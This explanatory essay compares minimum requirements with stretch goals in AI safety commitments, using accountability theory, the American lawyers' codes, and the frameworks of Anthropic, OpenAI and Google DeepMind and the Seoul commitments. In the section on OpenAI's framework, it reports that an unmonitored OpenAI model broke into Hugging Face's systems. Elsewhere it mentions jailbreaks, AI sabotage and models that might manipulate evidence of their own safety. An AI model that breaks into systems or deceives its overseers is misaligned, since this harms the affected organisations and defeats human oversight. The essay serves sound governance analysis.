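# Minimum requirements and stretch goals in AI safety commitments

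## What a minimum and a goal are, and how they differ

Many public commitments combine a minimum requirement, which the promiser must meet, with a stretch goal, which the promiser only aims for. Governments have made such promises about drinking water and the climate, and professions have written them into codes of conduct. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly do the same in their safety policies, most clearly Anthropic since February 2026.

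A hypothetical company has trained a large AI model, which is stored as a file of numbers called weights. A thief who copies the file can run the model and strip out its safeguards. As a minimum, the company promises that, from today, no criminal group will be able to steal the weights. Its goal is to make them safe by the end of 2029 from states too, whose intelligence services have far more money and skill. If a gang copies the file next month, the company has broken its promise. If a foreign intelligence service copies it in 2030, the company has missed its goal but has not broken its promise.

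### The basic terms

A minimum requirement (also called a minimum or floor) is the part of a commitment where falling short counts as a breach. A stretch goal (also called a goal or target) is the more ambitious part, which the promiser pursues but is not obliged to reach. Commitments usually state minimums with "shall", "must" or "will", and goals with "should", "aim" or "strive".

A commitment is enforceable when someone other than the party that made it can establish a breach and penalize it. A company's minimum may be unenforceable even if the company sincerely regards it as binding, for example because the company holds all the evidence about break-ins and nobody can fine it.

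Accountability is a wider notion. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it as an arrangement in which one party, the actor, has an obligation to give another, the forum, an explanation of what it did and its reasons for doing it. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition also fits companies, because the actor can be an organisation, the obligation can be taken on voluntarily, and the consequences can be informal. One of his examples is Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose public image and career were ruined by bad publicity after allegations of nepotism.

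Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks that the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from handing out information. On the looser view, a company that publishes a yearly progress report on a stretch goal and answers questions about it is already accountable, while on Bovens's view it is accountable only if someone could sanction it for a bad report. He also does not accept transparency as a substitute for accountability, because publishing a document does not by itself put it before a forum that will examine it. He doubts that the general public, or panels of interested groups, always count as a forum, because they often lack the means to judge and to sanction.

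A company can therefore be accountable for a goal that isn't enforceable. The company in the example may have no obligation to build a state-proof vault by 2029, but may still have to explain its failure to do so to a body that can respond. Reporting on a goal can also be a minimum requirement, in which case the company is allowed to miss the goal but must disclose that it did.

### Seven questions to ask of a commitment

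The company's two sentences leave most of what matters open. Suppose that it fills in the details like this:

| Question | Minimum: criminal groups | Goal: states |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company promise? | No criminal group can copy the weights | No state can copy the weights |
| By when? | From today, without a break | By the end of 2029 |
| Who measures it? | An outside security firm, which tries to break in every year | The company's own security staff |
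| Who judges it? | A regulator, on the firm's findings | Whoever reads the company's progress report |
| What does a failure cost? | A fine, and no new models until the company repairs the fault | A public explanation, perhaps some bad press |
| Who may change it? | The company, with the regulator's consent | The company alone, at any time |
| Does a rule tie the minimum to the goal? | Yes: every defence the company completes on the way to the goal becomes compulsory | The goal sets the direction in which the minimum moves |

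Given these answers, the minimum is enforceable and the goal is not. If the company's own staff replaced the security firm and the regulator, the promise to the public would no longer be enforceable, even though its wording would be the same.

Measuring a result and judging whether it breaks a promise should be treated as separate questions, because either can go wrong without the other. For example, a tester may report that a simulated gang reached the server holding the model weights but failed to copy them. Someone must then decide whether that was a breach. A company that does both jobs can measure the result carefully and still judge it leniently. Some promises are also harder to check than others. A tester can show that particular attacks failed, but nobody can show that a file is safe from attack by every state, so a promise to install named defences is easier to check than a promise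 of safety.

The power to change a commitment can undo all its other terms. An escape clause lets the promiser relax a commitment in stated circumstances, for instance if a rival presses ahead without safeguards. A promiser with an unlimited right to amend the commitment doesn't need an escape clause, because it can lower or drop the minimum at any time.

The rule in the last row is a ratchet, which moves a minimum or a pledge towards a goal over time and stops it from moving back. Without a ratchet, the company could reach 2029 with the same defences against criminals that it has today and announce a new target of 2033, all without breaking its commitment.

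### Commitments that look similar

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, set out their promises about severe risks in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they test for and limit those risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and noted that most risk management was still voluntary. Many frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer calls for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists thresholds in nine of 12 frameworks.

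Thresholds lead naturally to if-then commitments. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to put them there. In the primer's example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may keep it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

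That if-then commitment is a minimum, not a stretch goal, and its condition is an event instead of a date. If the safeguards are late, the developer has to stop and wait for them, whereas under a stretch goal it would continue and explain the delay.

In a tiered standard, such as the laboratory biosafety levels that some AI policies took as their model, the upper levels are requirements for different cases rather than goals. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quoted in 2025, a model with "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needed them during development as well. A developer must meet the upper tier's requirements if its model reaches that tier, and is not striving towards them if its model falls in the lower one.

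A single target can also have a safety margin. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a "buffer" because tests of dangerous abilities are imprecise. The developer should act when a model seems to be getting near the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it. Similarly, an engineer might design a bridge for twice its permitted load. The extra strength protects the minimum against error and is not a goal in itself. In the weights example, a company that built defences a little stronger than any known gang could defeat, simply to be sure of stopping gangs, would still have made only one promise.

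### Duty and aspiration

The distinction between a minimum and a goal is older than AI policy. In *The Morality of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1964) distinguished a morality of duty from a morality of aspiration. Duty starts with the basic rules that people need before they can pursue anything together. Aspiration concerns excellence and suggests a direction. Fuller thought that duty was the proper subject of law, and that aspiration could influence law but not be its direct object.

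Fuller placed duty and aspiration on one scale, with a pointer marking where duty ends. Wibren van der Burg, in *The Morality of Aspiration*, applies this to doctors. If the pointer is too low, there are too few binding rules, and a researcher devoted to curing cancer may sacrifice the patients at hand. If it is too high, doctors practise defensive, bureaucratic medicine for fear of lawsuits. Fuller himself warned that "the rigidities of duty may reach up to smother the urge toward excellence". Anyone who writes a commitment with a minimum and a goal has to place this pointer when they set the minimum.

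Stretch goals depart from Fuller's picture in one respect, because they need not be vague. In van der Burg's account, as one moves up the scale, moral reasons bind less, they become vaguer, and their interpretation becomes more personal. A stretch goal does bind less, but "Safe from states by the end of 2029" has a date, and an outsider could at least try to test it. A promiser can be exact about something it does not undertake to achieve, and this exactness makes it plausible that a goal could create accountability at all.

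Van der Burg cites the trade lawyer J. H. Jackson, who worried about treaties that contain both kinds of norm. States that get used to treating some clauses as aspirations may start to treat their strict obligations the same way.

### The American lawyers' code of 1969

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national association of lawyers in the United States, once tried to keep minimums and goals in one document under separate labels. Its first code, the Canons of 1908, had mixed statements of what a lawyer ought to do with minimum standards, in no particular order (Bowman, 1982, *The Proposed Model Rules of Professional Conduct*). The Canons were not designed for disciplining lawyers. They began as the principles of a small, select voluntary body and became a basis for punishing misconduct only after most states had adopted them (Niehoff, 2008, *In the Shadow of the Shrine*).

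The ABA adopted a replacement, the Model Code of Professional Responsibility, on 12 August 1969, and the great majority of American jurisdictions followed, according to the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct Preface*. The code had two kinds of provision under nine broad headings. The Ethical Considerations were "aspirational in character" and set out the objectives every lawyer should strive towards. The Disciplinary Rules were mandatory, and a lawyer who fell below them faced discipline. Niehoff matches the Ethical Considerations to Fuller's aspiration and the Disciplinary Rules to his duty.

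The separation did not hold. The drafters had invited disciplinary bodies to use the Ethical Considerations to help interpret the Disciplinary Rules. They had also phrased many of the aspirations as duties. The first, for example, made it the responsibility of "every lawyer" to improve the competence of the bar. Other Ethical Considerations merely repeated a Disciplinary Rule. One Disciplinary Rule, meanwhile, appeared to require lawyers to avoid "even the appearance of impropriety", which is hard to read as a minimum. Some courts, including Iowa's, concluded that a breach of an Ethical Consideration was enough on its own to justify discipline. Five states, including Illinois and Massachusetts, declined to adopt the Ethical Considerations, while Texas and Virginia adopted them without the statement that marked them as aspirational.

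In 1977 the ABA appointed a commission under Robert Kutak to review the code. Kutak objected to its aspirational standards because, as Niehoff quotes him, "too often they do not remain aspirational"; they tend to turn into enforceable rules. A lawyer could therefore lose a licence over a sentence that the drafters had meant as encouragement. Niehoff also notes that the code hardly distinguished a lawyer's work as an adviser from work as an advocate, and Bowman adds that the Watergate scandal, which involved so many lawyers, brought the whole code under hostile scrutiny.

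The commission submitted its 1981 draft to the ABA's governing assembly, the House of Delegates, in two versions, one with the old division and one with plain rules followed by explanatory comments. It recommended the plain rules. The House approved that version by a substantial majority in February 1982 and adopted the finished Model Rules in August 1983, according to the introduction to the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*. Some bar counsel, the lawyers who handle disciplinary cases, had wanted to keep the division. When their national organisation surveyed representatives of 13 states, all 13 opposed the change, although three of those states had no Ethical Considerations.

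The new rules kept an explicit aspiration, that lawyers "should" do legal work in the public interest, and bar groups began writing non-binding creeds of professionalism to fill the gap. The rule on diligence shows how a goal can become more like a requirement even under the new format. It required "reasonable diligence", while a comment beneath it added that a lawyer "should" act with dedication and zeal. After a review that reported in 2001, the ABA changed "should" to "must" in the comment and left the rule alone. Niehoff finds the result puzzling because it sets a modest standard and a demanding one for the same conduct, and both appear to be compulsory.

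Jackson feared that obligations would be treated as mere aspirations, but American courts treated aspirations as obligations. This is probably because the courts had power over lawyers' licences and used whatever text fitted the conduct in front of them, while no court had comparable power over states that neglected a trade treaty. A company that measures and judges its own safety promises is more like those states, so the danger is that it will come to treat its minimum requirements as aspirations.

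## How AI companies combine minimums and goals

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, separates minimums from goals more openly than other frontier developers do, and it does most of the measuring and judging for both itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, a complete rewrite meant to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. Four smaller revisions followed within five months. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

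Before the rewrite, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. It now argues that developers face a collective action problem, because if one careful developer stops to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. It therefore dropped its unilateral promise to hold back until safeguards were adequate. The new version separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

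### The three-column table

The policy's central table has four rows, one for each capability threshold. Two rows concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns AI that automates research. The left column describes the capability, the middle column summarises Anthropic's own plan, and the right column gives its recommendations for the industry.

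The recommendations in the right column are an unusual stretch goal because they set a standard for the whole industry, not just for Anthropic. Anthropic uses them as a "north star" for its planning and policy work, but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. They include no dates. At each threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that some kind of catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, but the recommendations do not prescribe particular defences. Anthropic had found the lists of controls in earlier versions of its policy too rigid for models that did not yet exist. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and would prefer the decision to rest with third parties that have authority over all the relevant developers. Until such bodies exist, an outsider who finds Anthropic's argument weak can criticise it but cannot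 establish a breach.

The middle column looks like the minimum, since Anthropic expects to carry out these plans whatever others do, and most entries use the words "we will". But according to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments from other parts of the policy and related documents, and adds no new plans. Readers therefore have to check an entry's source to see how binding it is, and this varies greatly from row to row.

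### Known chemical and biological weapons

The first row covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential, whether or not the weapon is new.

Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it has applied since May 2025. These include classifiers, AI filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic has committed to keeping them at least as robust as its first set, the Constitutional Classifiers. Trusted users can get exemptions, subject to access controls. The company also gathers intelligence on threats, has testers attack its safeguards, and pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Security controls protect the model's weights.

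The details of these measures may change, but the measures as a whole may not become less robust. Nothing requires this minimum to rise over time.

The industry-wide recommendation for the same threshold is for developers to make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of their weights will make individuals and fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this will probably require restrictions that jailbreaks cannot reliably defeat, or quick detection of misuse. It would also require precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates.

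In this row, the minimum is close to the goal. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation at all times but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt. If someone used a new jailbreak to extract working instructions for a nerve agent while the classifiers were still as robust as the original set, Anthropic might have fallen short of its recommendation without breaking its commitment.

### Automated research and development

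The fourth row covers AI that takes over the work of large teams of researchers in several fields, including energy and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress so much that all the other dangers in the table develop very quickly. It will consider the threshold met in either of two cases.

In the first case, Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. In the second, AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, for a ninefold increase in scale. A year at double speed would contain two years of progress, so scale would increase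 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic would not treat the threshold as met if AI tools made progress far faster than it would be without them, but other factors, such as a chip shortage, held the overall pace steady. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, a point it admits has been difficult to define, and it revised the test in both April and July 2026. The company both writes this test, which is the condition for its most demanding safeguards, and decides whether its models have passed it.

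The recommendation to the industry is much stricter at this threshold than in the first row. A developer should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The same should hold for malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. The developer should also argue that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. This argument should allow for the possibility that the models have manipulated the evidence.

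Anthropic estimates that this would take security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", and gives the same estimate in its row on novel chemical and biological weapons. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 3 should withstand criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. Level 4 should withstand the standard operations of the most capable state hacking groups, and Level 5 their top-priority operations, which might involve a thousand people and a budget of a billion dollars. In the example of the stolen weights, the hypothetical company's minimum is near Level 3 and its goal is near Level 5. Even a developer that reached Level 4 could therefore lose its weights to a leading state that made the theft a top priority.

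Anthropic's own plan for the automated-research threshold has five items:

- complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour and training that conflicts with Claude's Constitution, the public document on how Claude should behave;
- assess systematically how its models behave, partly by examining their internal workings;
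- make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bounty programme combined;
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

The plan and the recommendation differ in kind as well as in difficulty. On security, the recommendation is to make weights hard for hostile states to steal, while the plan is to finish research projects, which could succeed without making the weights any safer for now.

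The policy's rules on Risk Reports support the last item and also require some testing of the models' behaviour. The rest of the plan has no basis elsewhere in the policy, so it must come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's public list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of former goals, confirms this for the moonshot projects, the behavioural assessments and the internal search for jailbreaks. The table says Anthropic "will" do these things, but the policy's introduction describes Roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", and the footnote gives the weaker description precedence. The company plan for this threshold therefore consists largely of stretch goals worded as minimum requirements. When Anthropic retired its goal on behavioural assessments in October 2026, it did not have to amend the table.

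### What the Roadmap requires

The Roadmap covers security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards against misuse, and public policy. The RSP requires Anthropic to maintain a Roadmap and share it with all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic must also publish a version without sensitive details, report whether it achieves the goals, and set new ones when it does. It could miss every goal without breaching the policy, as long as it maintained a Roadmap and reported the misses.

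Anthropic may also change the goals, and the RSP does not name anyone who has to approve a change. The goals are protected only by a further aspiration, that the company will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company cannot reach it. Anthropic hopes that this expectation will act as a forcing function, meaning pressure to do work that an organisation would otherwise put off. Safety projects are easy to put off because they often need several departments to cooperate and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

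Many goals have a date, a description of success and an estimate of how likely success is. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or exceed the combined abilities of the people in its bounty programme, and Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic would judge the result itself, in a report comparing the two sets of findings, but the test is precise enough for outsiders to ask pointed questions about it.

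The estimates also help readers distinguish stretch goals from scheduled tasks. Anthropic was highly confident that by 1 April 2026 it would finish an internal report on how long it keeps customers' data, so that goal is weak evidence of ambition. Other goals concern public policy, such as the Roadmap of 19 October 2026's goal of a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

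The archive keeps the old wording of each goal beside Anthropic's reasons for changing it. For example, it shows that Anthropic moved the first deadline for one security project from 15 May to 30 September because it prioritized other security work. If the plan had been unpublished, the deadline could have slipped without anyone outside the company noticing.

### Risk Reports and outside review

Most of the firm duties in the new policy concern Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models. The company must publish one every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports described. If Anthropic determines between reports that it has such an internal model, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

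Each report must describe the threats, the test results and the safeguards, assess the risk that remains, and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must discuss whether Anthropic's models have crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether the company meets the corresponding industry-wide recommendation. It must also address any Roadmap goals that Anthropic missed or changed. The description of safeguards is partly binding, because Anthropic must either keep to it or report noteworthy departures. Anthropic can usually wait until the next report to disclose these, so the public may learn of a lapse months later.

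Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. The board and the Trust normally hear of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models (low marginal risk).

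An outside review is compulsory if the Trust requests one. Otherwise, Anthropic has to commission one only when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges whether the omissions are that serious. The table's entry on automated research mentions outside review without the condition about omissions, but under the footnote the detailed rules take priority there too.

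When a review takes place, its terms are fairly strong. The Trust must approve the reviewer, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. The reviewer sees nearly everything and may publish any criticism that does not disclose confidential information. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. However, the reviewer cannot stop a release, and Anthropic can make its decision before the review is complete.

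About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. It could find that a Risk Report was late, but it does not assess whether the safeguards were good enough. Employees may also act as a check, since at least 200 of them must receive the full report and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. If an investigation confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, the company must tell the board but need not tell the public.

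The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for making Anthropic more transparent, but noted that both still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Version 3.4 of the company's policy does not require this.

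### Who can change the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust, which has no veto under the policy. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect. The company can therefore lower a minimum at short notice, but doing so in secret would breach the policy.

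Some past revisions loosened requirements. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed several small failures to meet the letter of its first policy, including a round of tests that it finished three days after the three-month limit. The next version extended the limit to six months, because Anthropic thought that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Version 3.4 no longer gives all regular-clearance staff the full Risk Report. Other revisions made the policy stricter. For example, version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

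Each of these changes may have been sensible, but the late tests show that a company faces few consequences for breaking a rule when it also writes the rule, finds the breach and amends the rule.

Anthropic can also do more than its minimum. Under its policy, it may pause development or release in circumstances that its commitments do not cover. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

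### OpenAI's framework and release reviews

OpenAI has kept a more conventional minimum. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the safeguards for "High" and "Critical" models to "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The word "sufficiently" gives the leadership considerable discretion over which safeguards are adequate.

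The upper tier first came into use in 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company had concluded that the text, most of it from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was not monitoring the model. OpenAI then required monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its more capable models. This new minimum adds about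 20% to the computing required.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, adds further requirements. It divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board committee oversees them. OpenAI also commits to investigating failed safeguards, whether or not they led to harm, and to disclosing them where possible and appropriate.

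These reviews are minimum requirements that an event triggers. OpenAI's clearest stretch goal is in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026. A safety case is a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, and aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and is working on a framework to codify the practice.

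This is close to the "strong argument" in Anthropic's right-hand column, and neither company sets a date for reaching it. In the meantime, OpenAI's framework makes release depend on adequate safeguards, while Anthropic now promises to delay its models over inadequate safeguards only in certain competitive situations.

OpenAI has also begun a pilot in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026). A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, May 2026), covers legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so a breach of one is not automatically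 a breach of the other.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, sets levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches a level for misuse, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. For advanced automated research, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use.

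The framework recommends security levels but does not require them. It matches thresholds to levels on the RAND scale, up to Level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams. The review before release is therefore a minimum, while the security level is closer to a goal. Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind does not publish a list of dated goals with grades, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is on course to have Level 4 security by the time a model needs it.

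### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the 16 companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, and more companies joined later. Each company agreed to assess severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

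This minimum is strong on paper, but each company sets its own thresholds, and it is hard to show that a company has crossed a vague one. The signatories also promised to be transparent about how they carried out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. The text does not appoint anyone to judge compliance, and it sets no penalty. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its progress that cited the Preparedness Framework. Outsiders can discuss such a report, but OpenAI chose what to include in it.

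Version 3 of Anthropic's RSP may conflict with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic no longer promises to stop whenever it cannot make the strong argument that it recommends to the industry. Going ahead without that argument would break the commitments if Anthropic's recommendations mark the limit of tolerable risk, but nobody has the authority to decide whether they do.

### The four commitments compared

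The table applies the seven questions to all four. The Google DeepMind column refers to the version of September 2025.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the promiser promise? | Minimum: ASL-3 protections, Risk Reports and a Roadmap. Goals: the Roadmap's contents and the industry-wide recommendations | Minimum: adequate safeguards and a review before each new stage. Goal: full safety cases for training | Minimum: a safety case before release at a misuse threshold. Goal: the recommended security levels | Minimum: a published framework with thresholds, and no model whose risks exceed them. Goal: steady improvement in managing risk |
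| By when? | Protections now, reports every three to six months, Roadmap goals mostly by set dates, recommendations undated | When a model reaches a threshold or a new stage; goal undated | When a model reaches a threshold | Framework by February 2025; the rest undated |
| Who measures it? | Anthropic, with outside reviewers in some cases | OpenAI, with some outside assessors | Google DeepMind | Each company |
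| Who judges it? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and the Trust; an outside firm on procedure | Leadership, under the oversight of a board committee | An internal governance body | Nobody named |
| What does a failure cost? | No set penalty; missed goals go into the next Risk Report | Training may stop or a release may wait | A release waits | No set penalty |
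| Who may change it? | RSP: the board, after consulting the Trust. Roadmap: Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| Does a rule tie the minimum to the goal? | No, but ASL-3 protections may not weaken | No; a framework to codify safety cases is in preparation | No | No |

The delays in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind columns are self-imposed. A delayed release is expensive, so the promise has substance, but no outsider can require the delay under the framework alone. By the definition of enforceability used here, all four minimums are unenforceable unless a law or contract gives an outsider that power.

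### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The researchers based these criteria on established risk management principles from other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the whole process.

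The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the leading company could have gained 17 points by copying its competitors. The remaining 48 points represent practices that none of the 12 companies had fully put in writing.

The researchers graded the companies' documents, not their conduct, so a careful company with a vague framework could score lower than a careless one with a detailed framework. The grading also predates Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's new reviews, so the scores do not show whether either change was an improvement.

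Almost none of the frameworks gave a number for how much risk the company would tolerate, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. An outsider would need these details to show that a company had broken its commitments. Without them, a regulator or court that gained the power to enforce a framework would first have to decide what the company had promised.

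## The case that public goals create accountability

Supporters of public safety goals argue that they create accountability, because a company that has announced a goal has to explain itself if it falls short. Critics reply that the goals mostly disguise weak minimum requirements. Others think goals help only when someone other than the company enforces those minimums.

Holden Karnofsky's essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published the day Anthropic released version 3 of its policy, gives the fullest defence of public goals. Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite. He writes in a personal capacity, but he is defending his own design.

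He argues that companies dislike public embarrassment, so a public goal can influence them even if nobody can force them to meet it. Making the goal compulsory would add pressure, but nobody can foresee exactly what safety will require in a few years, and a company that cannot meet a requirement will be tempted to conclude that the requirement does not apply. A company should therefore bind itself only to what it is confident it can and should do, and publish its further ambitions as goals.

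### Embarrassment without enforcement

According to Karnofsky, the first RSPs relied on public and internal pressure rather than ironclad promises. A company that has publicly called a safeguard necessary will try hard to have it ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. Everyone inside the company also knows that the leadership supports the goal, so anyone who endangers it meets resistance and may have to answer to more senior people. Under the Roadmap, he expects a missed goal to embarrass Anthropic, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. He concedes that this is a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop training models, but thinks more realistic targets may make up for it. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when chasing his own record than when chasing the world record.

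Karnofsky's main evidence is Anthropic's ASL-3 defences against jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic would not have made them as strong without something like the RSP. Researchers prioritised the Constitutional Classifiers largely because of the pressure the RSP created.

Inventing the filters was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap and reliable. Other staff had to handle complaints that the filters blocked harmless questions, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and get the partners that offer Claude on other platforms to run the same filters. These people had different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without the RSP only some of them would have made the effort, and the defences would have been weak because so many things have to go right.

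Anthropic gives a similar account in its announcement of version 3 and adds that some other companies have since built classifiers against biological weapons. Both accounts are insiders' judgements about what would otherwise have happened. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the result justified the effort, and says in a footnote that the researchers might have spent their time better elsewhere.

A bigger difficulty is that the jailbreak defences were a minimum requirement, not a stretch goal. Anthropic had hoped that the RSP would compel it to treat such safeguards as conditions for training and launching new models. The success shows that a public requirement can change what a company does. It supports stretch goals only if, as Karnofsky believes, the result came mostly from publicity and the leadership's backing, and the threat of delay contributed little. He was well placed to see this,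 but the publicity and the threat always came together, so his experience cannot separate their effects. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, worries that Anthropic has now lost the pressure that came from having to stop.

Another of Karnofsky's observations fits stretch goals better. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, when staff have considered changing the filters or granting an exemption, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky thinks this discourages changes that would increase risk but doesn't rule any of them out. Bovens's definition of accountability includes this obligation to explain, although the report's readers could do little to Anthropic if they disliked the explanation.

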